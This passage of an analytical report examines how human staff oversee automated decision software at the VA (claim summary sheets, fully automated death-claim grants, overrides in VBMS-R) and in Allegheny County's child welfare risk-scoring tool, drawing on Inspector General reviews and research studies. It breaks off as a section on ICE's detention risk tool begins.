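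VA's lawyers did not allow for that trust. They considered it safe to rely on a single reading because processors had to review all the evidence carefully, whatever the sheet contained. Processors told the inspectors that the sheet was less helpful than they had expected because they had to verify it, and that they might rely on it alone despite the warning. The VA Office of Inspector General concluded that the sheet did not reduce the work of reviewing the evidence by hand.

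VA responded that the sheet was still a useful starting point for reviewing the file. That is plausible for a file of several thousand pages, where even an incomplete list of readings helps. The sheet could save much more time if VA could show that the software finds nearly every reading in certain sources, because processors could then search only the other sources by hand.

VA's performance targets for its contractors did not establish this. The contracts required the software to interpret typed text with 95% accuracy and handwritten text with 85% accuracy, which VA checked on samples of text. If a veteran's records contain ten handwritten readings, and each has an independent 85% chance of being read correctly, the software will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. For ten typed readings, the figure is about 60%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one doctor's bad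 handwriting can affect many pages, but an accuracy target for pieces of text can still make the summaries seem much more reliable than they are.

### Why VA's own checks found nothing

Before the inspectors reported, VA staff checked the summary sheets for 167 of the 183 claims, including most of those in the inspectors' first sample, and VA reported that the sheets were 100% accurate. A contractor later reviewed 37 sheets and found errors on every one.

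VA says its reviewers had noticed deficiencies and passed them on. The automation office then investigated only whether the programmed logic had malfunctioned. It did not count a missed reading as an inaccuracy if the software had worked as designed. VA therefore measured whether the software followed its design, but processors needed to know whether the sheet matched the veteran's records.

VA checked the final decisions even less. Its ordinary quality programmes reviewed only three of the 183 claims and found no errors. At the error rate in the inspectors' samples, three randomly chosen claims would all be correct about 39% of the time, so this result gave almost no reassurance.

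VA objected that the inspectors had examined an early prototype in a controlled setting, before the new office had enough staff or a finished quality plan. The Inspector General accepted that the review covered only one point in time, but pointed out that VA was using the prototype to decide real veterans' claims.

VA had a weaker argument for refusing to link its checks on the summary sheets to the accuracy of final decisions. It said the two were not directly linked, but the missing third reading suggests they are. VA is right that processors make errors of their own, and a comparison of sheets and decisions would have to separate those from the software's. For example, processors sometimes wrongly override the system's prompts to take certain steps.

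### Death claims that software granted without staff

The second review concerns Dependency and Indemnity Compensation, a monthly payment to the survivors of veterans who died because of their military service. VA uses a system that extracts data from documents such as death certificates and applies rules that VA staff wrote. If a claim meets all the rules, the system grants it, authorises payment and generates the letter without an employee's involvement. It sends all other claims to staff and cannot deny any itself.

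This makes the decision itself rules-based, whatever technology reads the scanned pages. So the federal safeguards for high-impact AI may not apply, even though the decisions are fully automated.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of roughly 8,100 automated grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. None of the 160 decisions properly listed the evidence, and 145 of the letters omitted "favorable findings". These are facts that VA has accepted in the claimant's favour, such as her marriage to the veteran, and they generally bind VA in later decisions. The Inspector General estimates that at least 8,000 of the grants had a legal or procedural defect.

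The available evidence supported most of the grants, so these defects do not mean that 8,000 people received money they should not have. Many concerned what VA told the survivor, and some were as minor as listing disabilities in the wrong order on an internal form.

Payment errors were much rarer; the inspectors found them in nine of the 160 cases. In such cases, the system had granted benefits for a death unrelated to service, failed to verify the claimant's eligibility, set the wrong start date or left out a caregiver allowance. Only the first two errors would put the survivor's entitlement in doubt. The inspectors do not report how many of the nine cases involved each type of error, so the number of survivors who had no right to the benefit is unknown.

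From these nine cases, the Inspector General estimates that at least 190 grants, or about 2%, had payment errors, totaling at least $2.7 million. These minimums are deliberately cautious, and the central estimates are 418 grants and $6.7 million. Both dollar figures combine overpayments and underpayments, so neither is the amount VA could recover.

VA objected to the sampling method. Half of the sampled grants were for deaths involving hypertension, which made up only about an eighth of all the grants, and VA argued that the inspectors had not explained how they determined that such claims were "more prone to error". The VA Office of Inspector General replied that it had not reached that conclusion. Early tests had suggested a higher risk, so it sampled more of these claims to check, then weighted the results to represent all the grants. It had also shared the method with VA at the start,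 and VA's quality staff had agreed with its error findings.

The reply answers the objection to the overall estimates, because weighting corrects for the extra hypertension cases. But VA also asked how the two groups compared, and the Inspector General did not publish separate error rates. Weighting also makes the estimates very sensitive to single errors, because each non-hypertension case in the sample represents more than 90 grants. This helps explain why the 90% confidence interval for payment errors runs from 124 to 713 grants.

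VA also maintained that its automated decisions comply with the law, which does not set a minimum number of favourable findings or require the decision itself to include them. VA still agreed to revise the letters.

The dispute over quality checks is more relevant to human oversight. VA's checklist for automated decisions covered whether the system had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and made the right decision to grant. Unlike the checklist for staff decisions, it did not cover everything the law requires in the letter. VA argued that the lists need not match because the staff version is designed to catch human variation, which a rules-based system does not have. But because the system is consistent, a faulty rule produces the same fault in every letter. An employee could have found it by comparing a single letter with the legal requirements.

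In April 2020, a VA analyst reported that automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. This error was much easier to find than one missing blood pressure reading, but reporting it did not get it fixed. VA closed the report that month without changing the system, reasoning that the decision and the letter together listed enough. The defect was still there when the inspectors looked at 20 more decisions from September and October 2025.

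VA has since revised the checklist, and the VA Office of Inspector General closed its recommendation about the checklist in July 2026. The office's recommendation to fix the automation was still open in late August.

### Faster decisions, and two measures of accuracy

At a House hearing in April 2026, VA official Margarita Devlin testified that the average time to process a claim had fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025. VA completed 1,418,000 disability claims between the start of the fiscal year in October and 22 March, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*.

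FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* partly attributes the faster processing to Automated Decision Support, but it cites no comparison to support this. Average processing time could also have fallen because of changes in staffing, priorities or the mix of claims.

VA's earlier comparisons have a similar weakness. By June 2023, it was completing automated hypertension claims in an average of 122.7 days, compared with 168.9 days for traditional ones. But a VA quality official acknowledged during the 2023 review that automated claims might be faster because VA gave them priority. That advantage would disappear if every claim had priority. Claims that qualify for automation may also be simpler. To isolate the software's effect, VA could randomly assign eligible claims to processing with or without it and give both groups the same priority.

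Retrieval software could well speed up claims processing. In July 2026, 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were at the evidence-gathering stage, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. But Representative Nikki Budzinski told the July hearing that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and that its tools often gave the remaining staff incorrect information. If so, correcting those errors takes up some of the time the tools save.

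The accuracy figures are also easy to misread. At the April hearing, Devlin put accuracy at more than 94%, but Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that this was the rate per issue. The rate per claim was 83.31%. A veteran who claims for a knee injury, hearing loss and hypertension raises three issues in one claim. If VA gets one of them wrong, its accuracy is 67% per issue, but the whole claim counts as wrong.

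The two figures are consistent. If each issue independently had a 94% chance of being right, about 83% of claims with three issues would be right on every issue (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94). Real claims vary in how many issues they contain, and errors may cluster in the difficult ones.

VA official Sandra Flint defended the per-issue rate because it shows where the errors are, whereas the per-claim rate counts a whole claim as wrong if it contains a single mistake. That makes the per-issue rate useful for training and correction, but a veteran waiting for a decision has more reason to care about the per-claim rate, which implies that about one claim in six contains at least one error. Neither rate separates claims that used the software from those that did not, so they don't support either VA's suggestion that automation has not increased errors or the suspicion of some Democrats on the committee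 that it has.

### Whether an employee decides every claim

At the July hearing, VA's acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, said that every disability claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation". This seems to conflict with VA's automated processing of death claims, which the Inspector General confirmed was still happening in October 2025.

Orifici's statement does not conflict with the automated system, because he was speaking about compensation that VA pays to disabled veterans, while the system pays survivors after a veteran's death. His statement would be wrong if it covered all VA benefits. Even for death claims, an employee is involved whenever the system cannot grant the benefit.

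The PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, also required VA to explain how its modernisation plan would incorporate several principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end". The VA Office of Inspector General found that neither the plan nor its later supplement disclosed that software was granting some death claims from start to finish. VA's lawyers had advised that the principles were aspirational and did not prohibit end-to-end automation.

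Orifici's statement establishes who decides a disability claim but not how much that person relies on the software. Devlin told the April hearing that Automated Decision Support can check, for instance, whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, and then shows the processor that this part of the claim "has been satisfied". The 2022 summary sheets listed readings that a processor had to interpret, but software that marks a requirement as satisfied has already done some of the interpreting. The processor must therefore check both the facts and the conclusion.

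VA expects to go further and has reported that generative AI will be able to carry out "preliminary adjudication" of disability claims, according to Thomas. He warns that even the designers of such systems may not fully understand how the systems produce their output, which could make errors harder for staff to detect. GAO has also found gaps in how VA manages processors' training. If the software drafts a decision from only two of three blood pressure readings, the processor will still have to find the third after reading a finished argument for the wrong rating.

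## Veterans' disability claims: overrides that were not justified

Processors at the Veterans Benefits Administration (VBA), the part of VA that handles disability claims, also make the opposite mistake of overriding software that was right. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimates that processors made about 50,800 overrides between April and September 2024. About 5,200 of these were wrong, and about 4,700 others were right but poorly explained.

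### What the software does and how a processor overrides it

Processors rate disabilities in a web-based system called VBMS-R. Its calculators suggest results, such as a percentage rating, and it warns of possible conflicts with the law. A processor overrides the system by changing a calculator's result or going ahead despite a warning. The system records each override and requires a justification. The inspectors looked at five types of override.

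The *evaluation builder* is a calculator that takes details of the disability from the processor and generates a percentage and a diagnostic code, which identifies the condition in VA's rating schedule. To change either one, the processor has to pick a reason from a list and write an explanation.

The *effective date builder* suggests the date from which VA owes the veteran the benefit. To override its suggestion, the processor selects a rule and explains her choice in writing.

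The system warns the processor to consider the *Housebound* benefit when the evidence shows that a veteran may qualify. A veteran qualifies if she has one disability rated at 100% and others that independently amount to at least 60%. Despite the benefit's name, she does not have to be confined to her home. The processor can proceed without granting the benefit by choosing a reason from a list.

*Reexamination* warnings concern medical examinations that check whether a disability has improved. Regulations limit when VA can order one, and the system warns the processor if a limit seems to apply, for example because the veteran is over 55. Here too, the processor overrides the warning by choosing a reason from a list.

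*Pyramiding* means rating the same symptoms twice under different diagnostic codes, which VA must avoid under the regulations. A veteran with two conditions in the same part of the body deserves a rating for each only if different symptoms support them. If the system detects a possible overlap, it displays a warning, which the processor can override by typing a justification in her own words.

### What the inspectors found

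VA's records contained 56,120 overrides for the six months. The inspectors sampled 298 and excluded 54, including overrides that processors had reversed before finishing the decision, which left 244.

The inspectors sampled each type of override separately and weighted the cases to represent all overrides of that type. They checked 137 reexamination overrides and 61 pyramiding overrides, although pyramiding overrides were about 40 times as common. On average, each sampled reexamination case represents about five overrides, and each pyramiding case about 425. Weighting lowers the share of unwarranted overrides across these two types from 48% to 19%.

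| Override type | Estimated overrides | Cases reviewed | Unwarranted | Warranted but badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housebound | 11,371 | 10 | None found | None found |
| Evaluation builder | 12,608 | 24 | None found | None found |
| Effective date builder | 162 | 12 | None found | None found |
| Reexamination | 664 | 137 | 482 (73%) | 16 (2%) |
| Pyramiding | 25,949 | 61 | 4,679 (18%) | 4,679 (18%) |
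| All types | 50,754 | 244 | 5,162 (10%) | 4,695 (9%) |

Reexamination and pyramiding together account for about 26,600 overrides, of which about 9,900 (37%) were unwarranted. The 90% confidence interval is about 7,200 to 12,500. It is wide mainly because the estimate of 4,679 unwarranted pyramiding overrides comes from just 11 cases.

On these figures, processors made about nine right overrides for every wrong one, so banning overrides would probably have made decisions worse. But the ratio varies greatly by type. Banning reexamination overrides would have prevented about 480 wrong ones and blocked only about 180 right ones. Banning pyramiding overrides would have prevented about 4,700 wrong ones but blocked more than 21,000 right ones.

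VA could instead have a second employee approve every reexamination override, since there were only about five per working day nationwide. There were about 200 pyramiding overrides a day, so checking a sample of those would be more practical.

The results for the other three types offer limited reassurance because they cover only 46 cases. Even if one in ten housebound overrides were wrong, a random sample of ten would contain no errors about 35% of the time.

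VA also reviewed evaluation builder overrides in fiscal year 2025 and found that about 64% were accurate, whereas the inspectors found that all 24 in their sample were warranted. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap, because if the true rate were 64%, a random sample of 24 would contain no errors only about once in 45,000 attempts. VA may have picked cases it already suspected, looked at a different period or used a stricter test, but the VA Office of Inspector General does not explain the difference. If VA's figure applied to all 12,608 of these overrides, about 4,500 would be inaccurate, nearly as many as the unwarranted pyramiding overrides.

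### Two overrides that were wrong

In one case, a veteran qualified for a temporary 100% rating. The regulation set that rating for six months, followed by 10%, so VA did not need another examination to decide when to lower it. The processor overrode the system's warning against a reexamination, scheduled one for three months later and continued the 100% rating. VA overpaid the veteran by about $16,000 and spent about $490 on the examination.

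In the pyramiding case, a veteran had two painful foot conditions, flat feet and plantar fasciitis. The processor rated the flat feet at 30% and the plantar fasciitis at 10%, using the same foot pain to support both ratings. The system warned of a possible overlap, but the processor went ahead, and VA overpaid the veteran by about $3,700.

VA agreed that both overrides were unwarranted. Neither case required a difficult medical judgment. In the first, the processor needed to know what the regulation prescribed after six months, and in the second, she needed to compare the symptoms behind the two ratings.

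### Right overrides with bad explanations

Explaining a correct override badly does not change what the veteran receives, but it makes the decision harder to check. Suppose two processors correctly override pyramiding warnings. One writes that the first rating covers pain and the second covers numbness, while the other writes only "reviewed". A quality reviewer can quickly check the first processor's explanation against the medical evidence, but she has to work out the reason for the second override herself.

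The 37% figure combines these cases with wrong decisions. FedScoop's *VA OIG: Improper overrides on disability claims software cause overpayment* calls all the overrides in that figure "wrongful", although nearly half were the right decision. Only the unwarranted overrides count as spoiled outputs in the override arithmetic.

The estimate of badly justified overrides is also less reliable than the estimate of unwarranted ones. The inspectors could use regulations and VA procedures to judge whether an override was warranted, but VA had never published a standard for a valid justification. When asked, VA told the inspectors that a justification should explain how the action "has a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". The inspectors then applied this definition to explanations that processors had written without it. VA accepted the results, but reviewers could easily disagree about what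 counts as reasonable.

A wrong override can look well documented, especially if the processor only has to choose a reason from a list. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Veterans Are Still Being Required to Attend Unwarranted Medical Reexaminations* (2023) describes the four reasons then available for overriding a reexamination warning. One was that objective evidence clearly showed the disability was likely to improve, but a processor could select it without identifying any evidence.

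The inspectors recommended in 2023 that VA make processors cite the evidence, for instance by naming the examiner who expected improvement and giving the date of the report. The VA Office of Inspector General closed that recommendation as implemented on 25 July 2024, more than halfway through the period the override review covered. The 2026 review does not separate overrides made before and after that date, so it cannot show whether the change helped.

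### What the $67,200 leaves out

The inspectors found that 12 of the sampled overrides cost VA about $67,200, but they did not project this figure to the other unwarranted overrides. Seven of the 12 led to about $60,800 in overpayments, and nine, including some of the same overrides, led to about $6,300 in unnecessary examinations.

As FedScoop notes, the sum is a small fraction of the $152.5 billion that VA paid disabled veterans in fiscal year 2024, but it comes from only a dozen overrides, while the $152.5 billion went to almost six million people. The sampling weights imply that the flat-foot case alone represents 425 overrides, which would mean about $1.6 million in overpayments. One case is far too few for a reliable estimate, but it shows that the total could be much larger.

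The figure also excludes future costs. Of the 96 unwarranted overrides in the sample, 76 could affect later payments or lead to unnecessary examinations. An error may cost nothing at first, partly because of how VA combines ratings. VA applies each further rating to the capacity that remains, then rounds the combined rating to the nearest ten. If a veteran has a 60% rating and improperly receives another 10%, her combined rating is 64%, which rounds back to 60%. If she later gets a legitimate 10% for another condition, the total rises to about 68%, which rounds to 70%. Without the earlier error, it would have stayed at 60%.

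Reexaminations can also distress veterans. VA acknowledged in a 2021 policy letter that some veterans feel anxious when they are notified of one, which can be invasive or make them relive traumatic events. The review does not put a dollar value on the correct overrides, so its cost figure cannot show whether overriding saves or wastes money overall.

### Why the errors went uncorrected

In January 2018, VA made checking overrides a duty of the quality teams that review individual processors' work in its regional offices. If a reviewer found an unwarranted override, the processor received feedback and the team monitored the correction. VA removed the procedure in February 2019 and formally ended the duty in July 2020.

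VA had found that the lists of overrides were slow to sort, included some that processors had already reversed, and mostly contained correct decisions. These were reasonable objections to reviewing every override, especially since the inspectors estimated that about 90% were warranted overall. But most of the reexamination overrides were wrong, and VA could have kept reviewing that small group.

In 2018, the VA Office of Inspector General recommended that VA automate part of the process to reduce unwarranted reexaminations. VA updated its system in April 2019 to warn processors about these reexaminations, but it had dropped its procedure for checking overrides two months earlier. A processor could therefore keep wrongly overriding the warnings without finding out. Some staff told the inspectors that they assumed their overrides were accurate because nobody had corrected them.

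The software made supervision even harder. One screen let quality teams review overrides, but several team members had no access to it, and a manager said there was no good way to filter the cases. One office had more than 15,000 reviews pending. A separate dashboard summarised overrides, but it could cover only 90 days at a time, included overrides that processors had reversed, and did not show which cases a quality team had checked. Some staff did not know that either tool existed.

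Inspectors criticized training more in the earlier reviews than in the 2026 one, where they mainly blamed a lack of guidance and feedback. In 2023 they found that VA's reexamination course was optional for the specialists who rate claims. The course also omitted a 2021 instruction to order a reexamination only if the law required it or before reducing a rating. VA later updated its training, and the Inspector General closed the related recommendation in July 2024.

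Training can also teach processors to choose a date out of habit. After the PACT Act expanded benefits for toxic exposure, VA gave processors a course on the new rules. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *The PACT Act Has Complicated Determining When Veterans' Benefits Payments Should Take Effect* (2025), every knowledge check in the course had the same correct answer, 10 August 2022, the date the law took effect. A processor could therefore pass without learning when to override a suggested date. A quality reviewer said processors had started choosing that date without fully considering whether it was right.

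### The recommendations and VA's response

The Inspector General made five recommendations in the 2026 review, and VA agreed to all of them:

- VA planned to define a valid justification for every type of override by 31 July 2026.
- It aimed to restore quality reviews with individual feedback by the end of 2026.
- It set a deadline of 31 March 2027 for a plan to monitor whether those reviews work.
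- It would decide by 31 January 2027 whether to improve or remove the screen for reviewing overrides.
- It was testing a replacement for the dashboard, due by the end of 2026.

All five were still open shortly after the report came out in late May, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's summary of *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides*. Individual feedback is probably the most useful of these changes, because better explanations alone would not have stopped the processor who counted the same foot pain twice. If VA also records why each justified override was necessary, it can find and fix the rules its software applies badly.

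### What a sample of overrides cannot show

The inspectors sampled overrides, so they did not examine cases where a processor followed the system. In some of those cases, the system may have prevented an error. Suppose 1,000 processors try to schedule unwarranted reexaminations, and a warning stops 900 of them while the other 100 override it. A review of overrides would find only the 100 failures, even though the warning had prevented 90% of the errors. The high error rate for reexamination overrides therefore does not show that the warning is useless.

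Other cases may be failures that nobody noticed. The effective date builder is the clearest example. Processors told the inspectors in the 2025 review that its suggestions were not always accurate and that they often had to know the right date already to correct them. VA staff showed the inspectors that the builder gave wrong dates for some claims involving a change in the law, including certain toxic exposure claims.

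One veteran, for example, applied on 10 March 2023 for disability benefits for a condition that doctors had diagnosed in 2014. A medical opinion linked the condition to toxic exposure during his service. The processor started the benefit on the day VA received the claim. The benefit should have started seven months earlier, on 10 August 2022, because he already met the criteria when the PACT Act took effect and had applied within a year.

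The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that in the Act's first year, 31,400 of 131,000 related claims (24%) had errors in the effective date. It does not report how many of these errors came from accepting the builder's suggestion. The later override review found that processors overrode the builder only about 162 times in six months, and that every override the inspectors checked was right. But processors can enter a date without using the builder, so the low number of overrides does not show how often they relied on it or how often it was wrong.

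The findings also may not apply to software that learns from data, because VBMS-R's warnings and calculators are rules-based and a processor can check them against the regulations.

To find the missing errors, VA would need an independent review of cases in which processors accepted the system's dates, ratings and warnings. The five recommendations do not include one.

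## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County: staff who caught wrong scores

VA's inspectors could judge overrides against written regulations. Staff who screen reports of child neglect have less to judge by, because they must decide from incomplete information whether to investigate a family. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, screeners began using a computer-generated risk score in August 2016. A technical fault made some scores wrong for more than a year, and researchers later checked whether staff had followed them.

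### How the tool scores a family

Suppose a teacher phones the county's hotline because a seven-year-old keeps coming to school hungry. A call screener writes down the allegation, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. She also runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which calculates a score from the records. A supervisor reads her report and the score, then decides. The county must investigate some calls, such as those alleging sexual abuse, whatever the score.

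Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe the first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018. It drew on demographic data and records of earlier child welfare cases, crime, behavioural health treatment and public assistance. Two models made separate predictions about each child:

- The re-referral model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate.
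- The placement model predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate.

The tool converted each prediction into a score from 1 to 20, with 20 the highest risk, and showed staff only the highest score either model gave any child. If a girl scored 1 for re-referral and 15 for placement, and her brother scored 10 and 3, staff saw a 15. The display marked scores of 15 or more as high risk and scores below 10 as low.

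A placement score of 18 or more for any child produced a "mandatory screen-in" label, meaning the county should investigate. A supervisor could still override the label by documenting a reason.

### The scores that were wrong

Some of the tool's queries to the county's databases wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier child welfare reports could look as if it had none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault as a natural experiment, since showing staff false scores on purpose would have been unethical.

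The researchers had the scores that staff saw between August 2016 and December 2017. They recalculated the inputs from the county's records and reran the model to get the scores staff should have seen. Then they compared calls with similar displayed scores but different correct ones. If staff had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated these calls at the same rate, whatever the correct scores were.

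The authors left out calls without a score, calls the county had to investigate and families already under investigation. That left 11,802 calls.

| Group of calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for the mandatory label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Correct score called for the mandatory label, after deployment | 71% |
| Staff saw the mandatory label | 66% |
| Staff saw the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
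| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Staff took the tool's scores into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but shifted towards the families with the highest scores.

Staff overrode the mandatory label in 34% of the calls where they saw it and in 43% of those where it was wrong, so they must have overridden it in less than 34% of the calls where it was correct. They could therefore tell wrong labels from correct ones to some extent, but they still investigated most of the families who were labeled by mistake. Some of those investigations were probably sensible, since the correct score could still have been high or the caller could have described something alarming.

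Staff were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated about the same share of families who should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. For scores that were too high, the authors found a clear difference only in the highest range. In automation bias terms, staff avoided omission errors more reliably than commission errors.

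The results of the investigations support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others.

The experiment has weaknesses. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so, so large errors were unusual. A "correct" score is only what the model should have calculated, and it may be wrong about the family. Some mismatches arose because county records changed after the call, for instance when staff identified a different adult as the perpetrator. An investigation could itself cause such a change and so make the recalculated score agree with the decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes affected scores much less than the false zeros did.

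The rate at which staff investigated the riskiest families rose from 58% to 71% after the tool was deployed. The displayed scores cannot easily explain this rise if staff investigated these families at the same rate whatever score they saw. Using the tool may have taught staff to pay more attention to family history in every case, including those where the score was wrong.

### Why staff could correct the scores

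Staff had two sources of information that the faulty scores lacked. One was the caller's account, which the first version of the tool did not use. The other was the family's history, which the tool was meant to use but sometimes counted as zero. Staff could read that history correctly in the same county records.

This probably explains why they caught more scores that were too low. A screener who finds four earlier reports in the records has a reason to investigate despite a score of 5. If the score is 19 and she finds nothing serious, she has to wonder whether the score reflects something she missed.

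Extra information can greatly improve a screener's choice of which families to investigate, even if she does not understand the model or find a fault in it. Suppose 100 families have the same score and 20 of them need an investigation. A screener who knows only the score has to guess which families to pick, and about one in five of those she picks will need it. Now suppose that callers describe immediate danger in 15 of the 20 families that need an investigation and in 8 of the other 80. If she investigates those 23 families, about two-thirds of them will need it.

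*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes staff going against the tool's score because of what they knew about a family. In one case, a high score seemed to come mainly from the father's records, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no record of the visit, and staff decided to investigate.

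An override can also be right when the prediction is accurate, because the screener has to judge whether the child is in danger, not how likely another report is. A couple in a custody dispute might report each other every few weeks, so a high predicted risk of another report would be correct even if the child were safe.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff also did well because they had learned to read the records before the tool existed and because the tool showed them only a number. If it had also displayed its inputs, staff might have noticed the false zeros. But they might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the records, as some VA processors said they might do with their summary sheets.

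Staff corrected individual cases, but this did not fix the tool. The fault lasted until late 2017, even though staff disagreed with its scores throughout that time.

### Racial disparities and accuracy

Cheng and colleagues compared staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family that scored 15 or more. They used corrected scores, so in some of the apparent disagreements staff had seen a different score. The comparison does not directly measure overrides.

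The county then supplied better data, and the team repeated its analysis. The figures below come from *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
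| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

In the original analysis, the gap was 20 points for the tool alone and 9 for staff using it, so the main finding still held. However, the gap was almost the same before the county introduced the tool. Staff reduced racial disparities only compared with a policy of using the tool alone, which the county never adopted.

The hypothetical policy would also have investigated nearly 60% of Black and white children combined, while staff investigated about 47%. A higher investigation rate leaves more room for a large gap between the groups, but the relative difference was also smaller when staff decided. Black children were 16% more likely than white children to face an investigation under staff decisions, compared with 36% under the tool alone.

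Staff may have narrowed the gap by discounting a family's contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. For instance, one screener wanted to reject a referral with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. The family had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times. Several staff said they ignored race, while five screeners said they considered it to allow for bias in who gets reported. A smaller gap is fairer only if the investigations that staff avoided were unnecessary, and these figures don't show whether they were.

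The effect on accuracy is unknown. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the new analysis, the tool was right for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer say which is more accurate.

Better data would not fully settle the question. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. If an investigation led to help that solved the family's problem, it counted as a mistake. If staff rejected a call that the tool recommended investigating, the child was less likely to enter foster care because the county had not looked into the case. The tool's recommendation could then look wrong even though the child was in danger.

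*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving staff access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. This is consistent with the Allegheny result, because the experiment compared staff with and without a score, whereas Cheng's team compared staff with the tool acting alone.

### What staff knew and the pressure to agree

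In 2021, Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most had used the tool for years but knew very little about how it worked. They remembered brief training on how to run it and view the score, but few recalled being told which factors it used or how it weighted them. The county published technical documents online but deliberately gave its staff little information, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

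Staff experimented with the tool by betting on the score before running it, and sometimes by running it twice, with and without one family member, to see what changed. Their guesses were often good, but they also drew some wrong conclusions. Some believed a larger family always meant a higher score, although the model gave the number of children a negative weight. One screener said the allegation had no effect, then saw a score rise after adding new allegations. The tool's second version had begun using broad categories of allegation in 2018.

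These mistakes matter because staff used their theories to decide when a score was too high. A screener who thinks the number of children has inflated a score may discount a correct warning. Staff who knew about a case could correct some errors without understanding the model, but they could still reject good scores for bad reasons.

Staff also felt pressure to agree with the tool. At monthly meetings, an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody knew of an official limit on overrides, but some believed they had exceeded an unspoken one. These staff said they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgment. One supervisor did not want to be "accused of not using the tool". A screener said the score had never changed her recommendation, but researchers then saw her change one because of a high score that was below the mandatory level.

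Supervisors had to write down their reasons for overrides, so the county could have examined those reasons as well as counting the overrides. But staff found this paperwork tedious. They also said that when they reported a suspicious score, they usually got an explanation of why it was right, and some stopped reporting problems.

Staff also faced pressure in the other direction, because the caseworkers who carried out investigations complained about cases they considered unnecessary. Those caseworkers could not see the scores that had prompted the investigations. All four supervisors and some screeners still found the tool useful when they were unsure what to do.

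### Criticism of the tool since 2022

By 2021, 26 states had considered predictive analytics for child welfare, according to an American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The paper calls it ironic that the Allegheny tool made decisions more complex and left call screeners to reduce its biases. If staff have to correct the tool's recommendations, the county needs another reason to use it.

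After the county deployed the tool, the share of investigations that ended without the county providing services or linking the family to an open case fell from 63% to 56%, according to De-Arteaga and colleagues. This suggests that the tool made staff better at choosing which families to investigate, but the comparison is only before and after, so other changes could explain the drop.

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) cites audits that found protected attributes and racially biased features in child welfare models. It also describes growing support among researchers for tools that help families meet their goals instead of predicting harm.

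One study tested language models on case notes from a Canadian agency. The models could help track a family's progress, but they missed developments that required a social worker's judgment, and staff most wanted help with those.

### What carries over to federal work

The Allegheny study is good evidence that trained officials can resist wrong outputs in real decisions, which people have done poorly in many laboratory experiments. But it covers one county and one fault, which mostly hid information that staff could find elsewhere.

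Many federal reviewers have only the information the software used. An examiner who checks a tool's summary of a disability file relies on the same file as the tool, and gains an advantage only by opening the records or getting new evidence, for example by phoning the claimant's doctor. An official screening résumés usually has only the application that the software has already processed. An administrative law judge who hears a claimant describe her pain is closer to the Allegheny screener, because the testimony may contain facts that aren't in any record.

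Reviewers can also lose this advantage as the software improves. If a language model reads the caller's account as well as the family's records, its output may be more accurate, but the screener will have less independent information for catching the remaining errors.

Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had worked without the tool. The newer staff were not necessarily worse, since following a good score more often can improve decisions. But they may have had less practice reaching a conclusion from the records alone. A federal agency that replaces experienced examiners with people who have always used a summary cannot assume that the new examiners will catch the same errors.

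Federal agencies would also struggle to measure the result, because they see outcomes for only some of the people they decide about. Allegheny learned most about the families it investigated, and a hiring office sees job performance only for the applicants it hired. To find out whether reviewers were right to turn down the other cases, an agency would need to investigate or re-examine a random sample of them.

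## Immigration decisions: tools that make one answer easier

Supervisors in Allegheny County had to write down a reason when they overrode the mandatory label, and staff found the paperwork tedious. ICE similarly requires staff to explain when they override its Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that recommends whether to detain people while the government tries to deport them. Between 2013 and 2017, ICE repeatedly changed what the tool recommended, which also changed which decisions staff had to explain.

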